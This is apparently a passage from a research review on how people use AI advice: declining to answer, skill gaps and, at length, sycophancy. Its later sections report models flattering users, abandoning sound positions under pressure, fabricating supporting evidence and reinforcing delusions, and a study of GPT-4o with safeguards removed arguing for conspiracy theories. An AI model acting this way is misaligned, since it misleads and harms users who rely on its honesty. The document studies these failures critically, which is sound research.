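In Shaw and Nave's experiments an answer was either right or wrong, but outside the laboratory people can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to a model affects whether people do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know. Some could also consult a model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose this model and these questions because the model almost always answered them wrongly.

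The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the versions with stakes, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% |
| 2, with stakes | 21% | 2% |
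| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with stakes and reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: answers shown without a request | 35% | 1% |
| 4, with stakes and reminders | 39% | 7% |

When nothing was at stake, people with access to the model answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people must therefore have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the model's wrong one. People with access to the model were nevertheless more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

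Monetary stakes led people with the model to consult it somewhat less and answer correctly more often, but they were still far less willing to decline to answer than people without it. In the third experiment with stakes, people without the model got 27% of the questions right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, losing an average of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with the model got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of about 36 cents.

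### Is it reasonable to defer?

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that it is sensible to rely on a source that is usually right. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their participants solved fewer than half of the puzzles alone, so anyone who expected the assistant to be right 90% of the time had good reason to follow it. At that accuracy, following it every time would have produced 90% correct answers, while the cautious behaviour in the first experiment would have produced about 67%. On this view, people lose accuracy when the assistant is wrong because they are following a good habit in a setting designed to make it fail.

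Marcoccia and colleagues designed their questions to meet this objection. They argue that following the model could not be sensible delegation because it was nearly always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing this, and whether a decision is reasonable depends on what the person knew at the time. Three more capable models that the researchers checked often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to such models could reasonably expect a correct answer about a film. The experiments show that people treat a fluent answer as a reason to stop saying "I don't know", but whether they do so as much when the model is usually right remains untested.

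The objection is weaker when answers are easy to check. Anyone can test an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in a few seconds by adding two prices. Accepting a wrong answer there is over-reliance even if the source is generally good, because the check was worth the effort, at least for someone paid for accuracy. The strongest evidence comes from the condition with incentives and feedback. Participants in that condition solved 64.2% of the puzzles alone, the assistant was right only half the time, and they could see each mistake as soon as they made it. They still followed most of the assistant's wrong answers when they consulted it. However, six puzzles with the assistant gave them little time to learn how unreliable it was.

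Checking was much harder in the film experiments, since the answers were small details that few websites mention. A person who has never noticed the colour of a uniform might reasonably write down the model's answer, but a confidence rating of 76 out of 100 is difficult to defend because it assumes that the model is quite reliable on such details.

### Why people missed right answers and accepted wrong ones

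A weak ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones would explain both why the medical participants failed to use good advice and why the puzzle solvers followed bad advice. The medical participants need not have distrusted the model. Their final lists contained nearly the same share of relevant conditions as the models' suggestions, as one would expect if they believed the model but could not tell which suggestion was right. The puzzle solvers were not much better judges, rejecting 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones.

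The form of the answer then determines which kind of error people make. In the puzzles, the assistant gave one number and people could complete the task by copying it, so they adopted it whether it was right or wrong. In the medical trial, the model typically offered two or more possibilities, about a third of them relevant, and the user had to choose among them and decide what to do. People who are poor at judging answers will therefore be as accurate as the model when it gives a single answer, but may reject the best option when it gives several.

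Another possible explanation is that people accept answers that agree with their first impression. The assistant's wrong answers to the puzzles matched the intuitive ones, and some medical participants asked leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" But this can't be the main explanation for the puzzle results, because people accepted correct answers, which contradicted the intuitive ones, even more readily.

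The two studies also differ in how much the user's input mattered. In the medical study, incomplete messages kept participants from getting some of the right answers, as the amplifier comparison would predict. In the puzzle study, the quality of the message did not affect whether the answer was right, and the errors came from the assistant. In both, much of the final result depended on what people did with the answer, a step that the comparison leaves out. Both studies measured performance while people had the model, so they do not show whether people reason worse once it is gone.

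Researchers could test whether the form of the answer explains these results by swapping the formats. If it does, medical users given one firm diagnosis should follow it far more often, including when it is wrong, and puzzle solvers given three candidate answers should miss the correct one more often.

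## Experiments on who gains from assistance

If language models amplify human input, assistance should widen the gap between people who are good at a task and people who are not. Most experiments on office work have found that the gap shrinks. A few studies have found that it grows, and in one of them the weaker participants did worse than similar people who worked without a model.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise two early studies in which AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Noy and Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT worked faster and wrote better, and the weakest writers improved most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant.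 The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novice and less skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved.

Employers had already selected the people in both studies for similar work, so the differences among these people were fairly small. Cruces and colleagues wanted to know whether a model also narrows the larger differences that go with education.

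### An experiment on education

Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina in late 2025. The 520 less educated participants had finished high school but completed less than half of a college or university program, if any. The other 654 had completed more than half, and most of them had graduated. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution, and could earn up to about $18 for a good reply. About half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded.

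A model graded the replies, giving two thirds of the weight to content and one third to writing. Two economics students also graded a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used the assistant, and the correlation between their grades and the model's was above 0.9. Right after the task, everyone answered three questions about the same case without the assistant. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Zero is the average score of the less educated group without AI.

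| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up, after working without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up, after working with AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The assistant helped both groups and reduced the gap between them to about a quarter of its original size, so the gain in the amplifier sense was about 0.25. The remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. With the assistant, the less educated group also scored far higher than the more educated group did without it. Participants with the assistant were more likely to find the cause of the problem, so better prose was not the only reason for the higher scores. The share who found it rose from 50% to 84% in the less educated group and from 65% to 88% in the more educated group.

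The chat records help explain why the gap shrank so much. Participants in both groups who used the assistant sent it about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. About two thirds asked it to draft the reply. The more educated participants gave more detailed instructions and were 7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific prompt. Overall, 64% of users pasted the assistant's text into their reply unchanged, and the less educated were 10 points more likely to do so. Better input may therefore have given the more educated group a small advantage, as the amplifier comparison predicts, but the assistant's own contribution was much larger.

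The follow-up questions test whether participants had passed on an answer they did not understand. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated did slightly better. Cruces and colleagues then compared participants who had asked for a lot of help. Those who spent longer than the median time on the task averaged 0.73 on the follow-up, while those who spent less averaged 0.07, although the two groups' replies to the boss had been equally good. People chose how long to spend, so the more interested or able ones may have taken more time. The questions also concerned a case that participants had just finished, so they measure how much of it people remembered and understood rather than whether they would solve the next one better.

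### Cover letters

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found levelling in a real labour market. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, introduced a tool for subscribers to its more expensive plans that writes a cover letter from the job description with one click. Cui and colleagues analysed more than 5 million applications from before and after the launch. They measured how well each letter was tailored to its job by comparing its distinctive words with those in the description.

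Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average. This effect was modest partly because subscribers used the tool for fewer than one in five of their applications. The effect was smaller for workers whose earlier letters had been better tailored. Each standard deviation of earlier skill reduced it by 54% of its average size, so a worker two standard deviations above the mean would have gained nothing. However, better writers spent longer editing the tool's drafts, and applications edited for longer were more likely to win a job offer.

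Because of this levelling, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by an employer fell by 52%. It fell whether or not the worker had used the tool for that letter, since employers could not tell which letters were written with it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which reflect their past jobs on the site. A tool that helps weak writers produce better letters may therefore do little for newcomers, who have no such record. The measure of tailoring is narrow, because a letter that repeats the words of the job description scores well even if it is unpersuasive.

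### Where weaker people lost or stronger ones gained

The clearest case of assistance widening the gap between stronger and weaker performers comes from Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners for the experiment reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. For five months, a randomly chosen group could ask an assistant built on GPT-4 for business advice. On average, access had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, and those whose businesses were doing well may have done over 15% better.

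This pattern matches popular versions of the amplifier comparison, in which the weak lose outright, but it did not arise in the way they describe. Otis and colleagues found no sign that the two groups asked different questions or received different advice, but the groups differed in which advice they acted on. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research in the field, explains that stronger owners were more likely to carry out advice specific to their business, while weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations. The quality of the owners' prompts therefore does not seem to explain why the gap widened. The review also cites a study in which AI did most to encourage people without management experience to start a business, so a model may make it easier to start a business without making it easier to succeed.

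Both sides often cite an experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with or without the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe and wrote plans and marketing text for it, which GPT-4 could do well. Their answers averaged 4.4 out of 10 for quality without the model and 5.7 with it. The other half had a spreadsheet and interview notes, and had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that the spreadsheet looked sufficient, but details in the notes changed the answer. Without the model, 84% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those who had it and 60% of those who had also received a short training in how to prompt it.

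Graders who did not know the right answer rated the recommendations written with GPT-4 as clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong. The model had therefore improved the argument while making the conclusion worse, which is the eloquent muddle critics warn about. But most of these consultants would have been right without the model, so it was introducing errors rather than amplifying their own. The result is also an average loss, so it does not show whether the gap between strong and weak consultants changed.

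Studies of software developers have had conflicting results. According to Cruces and colleagues' review, less experienced developers benefited more in three field experiments with 4,867 developers, but work records of more than 160,000 developers showed benefits mainly for the experienced. The developers in the records chose whether to use AI, so the experienced ones who used it may have differed from those who did not. Cruces and colleagues also mention a university debating competition in which the more able participants gained more.

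### Skill in using AI

People can also differ in how well they use a model, regardless of what they know about the task. Anand and Idan tested whether this matters in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), with 179 students, mostly in engineering, at Texas A&M University. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

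The benefit of ChatGPT did not depend detectably on students' grades or on how much they knew at the start. Students skilled at using AI benefited more. Anand and Idan define this skill as writing precise prompts, checking the answers and refining them over several turns. Students who knew little about the subject gained most if they had this skill and much less if they did not. Anand and Idan conclude that AI narrowed inequalities based on grades and knowledge but created a new one based on skill at using AI.

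The first half of that conclusion is overstated. If ChatGPT had added the same amount to everyone's score, the gap between students with high and low grades would not have changed, and the statistical test would have given the same result. The results suggest that the gap did not widen much, not that it narrowed. Also, 20 students left the group without AI before the final test, compared with 9 in the ChatGPT group, so the remaining students may not have been comparable.

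The second half depends on how the researchers measured skill in using AI, and the paper is unclear about this. It lists the skill among the things students rated in themselves before the study, but then says that students were not asked to rate it and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. It also gives the statistical significance of the skill's effect but not its size. The size would be more useful, because skilled users of a tool can be expected to benefit more from having it.

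The skill may depend partly on knowing the subject, since checking an answer usually takes some knowledge of it. Anand and Idan also gave some of the beginners who had ChatGPT a map of which topics to study and in what order. These students averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and their scores varied less. The map seemed to help the students least skilled with AI the most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The benefit of the map was only borderline significant, but it suggests that some students had trouble because they did not know what to ask.

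### Study materials checked by a tutor

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied students who did not have to question a model themselves. In a first-year economics course at a British university, the lecturer for the second half used Google's NotebookLM to turn slides and readings into podcasts, answers to common questions, and study guides with quizzes. A tutor the students knew checked and corrected everything before release. The first half of the course had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Each year, 85 students took two exams, one for each half of the course, each worth 50 marks.

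Dang and Nguyen compared how the two halves changed from one year to the next. By this measure, the materials raised marks by an average of 2.34, and about three quarters of the benefit went to the lowest-scoring fifth of students. The share of marks below 30, an important boundary for British degree grades, fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in the half with the materials and rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in the other half.

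Much of the estimated benefit comes from the half without materials, where the average fell by 1.61 marks, while the average in the half with materials rose by only 0.73. If the materials drew students' revision time away from the half without them, some of the apparent benefit was a transfer of effort. Dang and Nguyen point out that students who did well in one half were, if anything, more likely than before to do well in the other, which is not what one would expect from such a transfer, but they can't rule it out. The average benefit also depends on a few very low marks from the first year. Without the eight weakest students from that year, it falls to 1.41 marks and is no longer statistically significant, though the change in the share below 30 remains.

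Students said in interviews that the tutor's name was a reason to trust the materials. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA [graduate teaching assistant]." But no group received the same materials unchecked, so the study can't show whether the checking helped weaker students or whether any good podcast and quiz would have done so.

### How scores can imitate levelling

Some apparent levelling comes from the way researchers measure performance. For example, a maximum score leaves people near it little room to improve. Among participants with AI in the Argentine experiment, about 21% of the more educated scored at or near the maximum, compared with 13% of the less educated. This ceiling may have hidden a little of the remaining gap, but most participants scored below it, so it can't explain why the gap shrank by three quarters.

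Regression to the mean is harder to notice. A test score reflects luck as well as ability, and people with the lowest scores have on average had bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. As a hypothetical example, suppose luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, and the top half of a group averages 70 on a first test and the bottom half 50. On a similar second test without help, the same two halves would average about 65 and 55. If everyone then received a tool that added exactly 10 points, they would average 75 and 65. The bottom half would appear to have improved by 30% and the top half by 7%, although the tool added 10 points for both.

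The consulting experiment may have this problem. Consultants who scored in the bottom half on a first task, done without GPT-4, scored about 43% higher on a different task done with it, and those in the top half scored 17% higher. Across all the groups, a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored, on average, only about 0.17 points higher on the second. GPT-4 may have weakened the link between the two scores, but much of the original gap between the two halves would probably have disappeared without it.

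The remedy is to split a group without AI in the same way and see how far its weaker members catch up. In Anand and Idan's group without AI, the students who started with the lowest scores improved most. Improvement was more even in their ordinary ChatGPT group. Without this comparison, a researcher who saw weak students catch up while using AI might credit the model, even though they would have caught up at least as much without it.

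Cui and colleagues' estimate is also open to doubt because they measured skill by each worker's earlier letters and did not account for any catching up by weak writers without access over the same period. However, workers with access had typically written dozens of letters before the launch, so their averages depended less on luck. The Argentine experiment avoids the problem by grouping people by education rather than by an earlier score. The Kenyan study grouped owners by earlier performance but compared each group with similar owners who had no assistant, so regression to the mean can't explain why the weaker owners with an assistant fell behind the weaker owners without one.

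### Task difficulty and judgement

In *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*, Tao An (2025) attributes the conflicting results to task difficulty. On routine work, the model raises novices to a level of competence that experts already have. On complex work, experts can direct and correct the model, but novices can't tell a good answer from a plausible mistake. An bases this account on published studies and on informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, and presents the observations as a source of hypotheses rather than a test.

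Whether the model can do the task seems to matter more to the results than how complex the task is for a person. The Argentine task was complex, requiring people to combine a chart, a table and text into a diagnosis, and the gap still narrowed.

Dang and Nguyen instead emphasise who has to decide which output to accept. They call the work of separating good output from bad the "judgement burden", and argue that it is heaviest for weaker students, who have less knowledge to check with. In their account, weaker students gain most if a tutor does the checking, while stronger students gain most if students must do it themselves. This fits the Kenyan result closely, but it fits the Argentine one only if the quality of the output also counts. Participants there decided for themselves what to accept, and most of them pasted in the assistant's text, yet the gap shrank. Dang and Nguyen allow for this,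 since they consider the burden light when the output is reliably good.

A calculation shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose that, working alone, a stronger user answers 80% of questions correctly and a weaker user 40%, a gap of 40 points. The weaker user accepts every answer the model gives. The stronger user recognises every wrong answer and works out those questions alone, getting 80% of them right.

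| Model is right | Stronger user | Weaker user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 70% | 94% | 70% | 24 points |
| 45% | 89% | 45% | 44 points |
| 30% | 86% | 30% | 56 points |

If the model is right with probability p, the gap is 80 × (1 − p) points. It exceeds the original 40 points when the model is right less than half the time, and below 40% accuracy the weaker user would do better alone. Neither person's behavior changes between rows, but the model narrows the gap in the first two and widens it in the last two.

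The gap widens only if both explanations hold. If the stronger user also accepted every answer, the gap would disappear however bad the model was, because a bad model would pull the stronger user down to the weaker user's level. Real experts are worse judges than the one in this example, and the questions a model gets wrong may be the same ones people find hard, so the true gaps would differ from those in the table.

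In this account, as in the medical and puzzle experiments, much depends on what the user does with the answer. This would also help explain why consultants trained in prompting chose the wrong brand more often than the untrained group, since better prompts do little to protect a user from a convincing wrong answer. However, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

These experiments also don't measure the effect of unequal access, because they gave people in the same group equal access to a model. Toyama's first reason for expecting technology to widen gaps was that richer people have better access to it. Cruces and colleagues note that more educated workers already use AI more, which could cancel some of the narrowing they found.

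### What stronger models should change

On any fixed task, a more accurate model should narrow the gap. In the calculation above, raising the model's accuracy from 45% to 95% shrinks the gap from 44 points to 4. But people with better models also attempt harder work. An expects the gap to widen on whatever tasks are then at the limit of the model's ability, and argues that these will always be the most valuable. If so, stronger models would reduce inequality within each existing task but not in the job as a whole.

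Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality can rise at some stages and fall at others as AI improves. The result depends partly on whether people who are good at one part of a job are also good at the other parts. If AI takes over the writing, for example, weak writers who are good at dealing with customers could overtake strong writers who are not.

None of these experiments varied the model's strength, so none can show what a better model would do. The Kenyan study and the consulting experiment both used GPT-4, which suggests that their results differed more because of the tasks than because of the model. Experiments from different years are also hard to compare. In 2023, GPT-4 made consultants worse at a business problem that combined figures and text, while in 2025, GPT-4.1 made people in Argentina much better at such a problem, but only the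 consulting problem was designed to mislead the model.

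## Repeated exchange: agreement with the user and feedback

In a long conversation, the model's answers affect what the user types next. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to pressure from users, gives the example of a team lead who suspects, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the model agrees, the next message may treat the sabotage as a fact and ask for help with a complaint. The finished complaint then makes the sabotage look better established, although nobody has learned anything new about the colleague. Here the model's feedback strengthens the original suspicion. The model would weaken it by pointing out that people miss deadlines for many reasons.

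Marcoccia and colleagues found that even a wrong answer can make people more confident. In a repeated exchange, users carry that extra confidence into their next message.

### Why training can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Post-training can produce it because people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers to mistaken users, and 55% of the time they prefer the answer that agrees with the user. Agreeing then earns slightly more reward on average. A model that learns to maximise this reward, without any other constraint, will agree almost every time rather than 55% of the time.

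In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants rated answers that affirmed their behaviour 9% to 15% higher in quality than answers that criticised it, and said they were more likely to use the affirming model again. Training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a paper in *Nature* cited in *Pander Score* (2026).

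Developers also train models against sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. According to that documentation, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and has used a training reward to discourage sycophancy.

Users also seem to like agreement only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people discuss decisions with an ordinary chatbot and one instructed to be more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with criticism rather than with stronger affirmation, so both results would make sense if people like about as much agreement as current models already give them.

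### How often current models give way

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice. On 3,027 general questions, human advisers endorsed the person's actions or plans 39% of the time. The models' rate was reported as 48% higher on average, which seems to mean percentage points and would put it at about 87%. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

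Newer models still favour the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, some released as recently as September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models in longer conversations. A language model played a user who sent five messages, repeating requests and pushing back, and another model graded the replies. In the 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, the share in which a model gave way or flattered the user ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 and 27% for GPT-6 Astra to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About two thirds of the failures were mild, meaning that deleting the offending sentence would not have changed the recommendation.

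Almost all the failures (94%) came after the first reply, which suggests that they build up during the conversation. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position because the user insisted, which happened in a third of conversations on average. No model failed by refusing to change its position when the user supplied good evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, where only one made a particular model fail, kept that one, so these rates do not show how often models give way in ordinary use.

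### Advice about one's own conduct

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to see whether affirmation changes how people judge themselves. In two of them, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whose behaviour readers had condemned, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a critical chatbot for eight rounds.

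After the live conversations, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where affirmation raised people's sense of being in the right by 1.5 to 2 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1 to 1.5 points. In messages to the other person in the conflict, half of the participants who got affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who got criticism. A friendlier tone did not change these judgements, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI.

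One possible reason is that the affirming replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. But the experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some people may have been right to feel more sure of themselves. Each participant also had only one conversation, so the results show that agreement can shift people's views but not whether the effect grows over time.

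### A bias learned, enlarged and returned

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used experiments with 1,401 people to study effects that build up over time. The main experiment used an image classifier rather than a language model. The classifier's answers did not depend on what the participant thought, so the experiment tests how people pick up a machine's distortion rather than how they respond to sycophancy.

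Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on these answers, then had 50 new people judge hundreds of groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer first, then saw the classifier's and could change theirs. Another chain of participants did the same, but saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's. The table shows how often each group of participants answered "more sad".

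| Stage | Chain with AI | People only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Classifier or people trained on the first group's answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New group, before seeing others' answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, while seeing others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The classifier increased a bias of about 3 percentage points to 15, a roughly fivefold gain. The people who used it became steadily more biased, reaching 61.4% in the last of six blocks. These figures count only the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's, so they had learned a tendency from it rather than copied its answers. In the human chain, the bias did not grow significantly at any stage.

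The classifier enlarged the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It then answered "more sad" every time. Since the pictures gave no clue to the label, this was the best strategy, and it was right 53% of the time. When they trained the classifier on correct answers with the same slight bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. A slight preference among raters for agreement can become consistent agreement in a language model for much the same reason.

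Participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the classifier disagreed with them, compared with 11% when they knew the other answers came from people. When Glickman and Sharot presented the classifier as a person, or people as an AI, the bias still grew, but only to about 55%.

This is strong evidence that a machine can enlarge a human bias and pass it on to other people. It covers only one cycle, though, because nobody trained a second classifier on the more biased answers. Working with an algorithm can also improve people's judgement. In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

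### A formal model of belief spiralling

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, use a mathematical model to ask whether a careful reasoner could talk themselves into a false belief with a chatbot's help. The user wonders whether a false claim is true, for example that vaccines are dangerous, and starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

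1. The user states a view, chosen at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic, and reports whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
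4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot always picks at random and reports truthfully.

Each report multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. One report in favour of the false claim takes the user from 50% to 60% sure of it, and a second takes them to 69%. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. Reaching 99% requires 12 more reports for the claim than against it.

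These assumptions imply a tipping point. If the user's belief in the false claim is q, the next report supports it with probability

πq + 0.4 × (1 − π)

Once this exceeds one half, the belief tends to grow. At π = 0.8, the tipping point is q = 52.5%, so one misleading report at the start is enough to push the user past it. At π = 0.5, the tipping point is 60%. If π is below about 0.17, there is no tipping point, and a user can become certain of the false claim only through a long run of bad luck.

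Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare without sycophancy, significantly more common at π = 0.1, and happened in half of all conversations at π = 1. In that last case, the replies contain no information about the world, and users become certain of whichever view they stated first. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's view, caused fewer spirals.

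They then tested two remedies. The first stopped the chatbot from making anything up but still let it choose which true evidence to report. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still rose with π. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, the chatbot can find at least one that favours the false claim 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas a random pick favours it 40% of the time. The second remedy told the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let them estimate π from its replies. This helped more, especially at high values of π, where the constant agreement was easy to notice. But at values from 0.1 to 0.5, informed users still spiralled more often than users of an honest chatbot. Combining the remedies did not remove the problem either, because selectively reported truths were harder to detect than inventions.

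Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we should not be surprised that real people are. But the user in their model has no source of evidence except the chatbot, whereas real people can ask a friend, look something up or lose interest. The model shows that a feedback loop can produce false certainty even when the user reasons carefully, but it does not predict how often this happens.

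Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a related conclusion and test it on people. In their model, the chatbot supplies examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true. Users' beliefs get no closer to the truth on average, but each user becomes surer of their own hypothesis. In the experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the hidden rule, that all three numbers are even. GPT-5.1 gave them further examples over three rounds. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might get 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

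With the model's default behaviour, 5.9% of people found the rule, and their confidence rose about as much as it did with explicitly sycophantic instructions. When the examples came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found it, though more people dropped out of that group, which may have affected the comparison. When the model was told to flatter people but not which examples to use, 11.8% found the rule. This was no lower than the default rate, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than praise. With examples chosen to contradict the user's guess, 14.1% found the rule, about half the rate with random examples.

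### Reported cases of delusion

Chandra and colleagues summarise news reports of people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that the chatbot was being sycophantic but carried on, as some informed users do in the formal model. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, and the reports link serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

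These cases are evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but we can't estimate from them how often this happens. ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported or how many of the people in the reported cases would have become deluded anyway. Someone who is already becoming unwell may also spend more time with a chatbot, which would make the conversations partly a symptom.

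### When the model contradicts the user

The same kind of conversation can also weaken a false belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model the researchers had told to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief in the first three experiments.

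| Model | Arguing against | Arguing for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as good at strengthening belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it. People rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory. With the instruction, the share of its checkable claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%, and belief in the theories rose about a third as much. Some harm remained, consistent with the finding from the formal model that a one-sided choice of true facts can still mislead.

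The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99% sure after GPT-4o argued for it. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, brought this down to 10%. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory ended up, on average, believing it 5.8 points less after the correction than they had at the start.

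In these experiments, the researchers chose which side the model took, but Conlon and Schwardmann tested what happens when the model is free to agree with the user. They had 1,510 American adults each make ten decisions, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

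The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The gap between their decisions was 1.03 standard deviations without a conversation and about 0.81 with one, so the gain (the ratio of the second gap to the first) was about 0.8. The more sycophantic chatbot, for which 77% of considerations supported the user, left the gap about the same as without a conversation. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, 82% expected the gap to grow.

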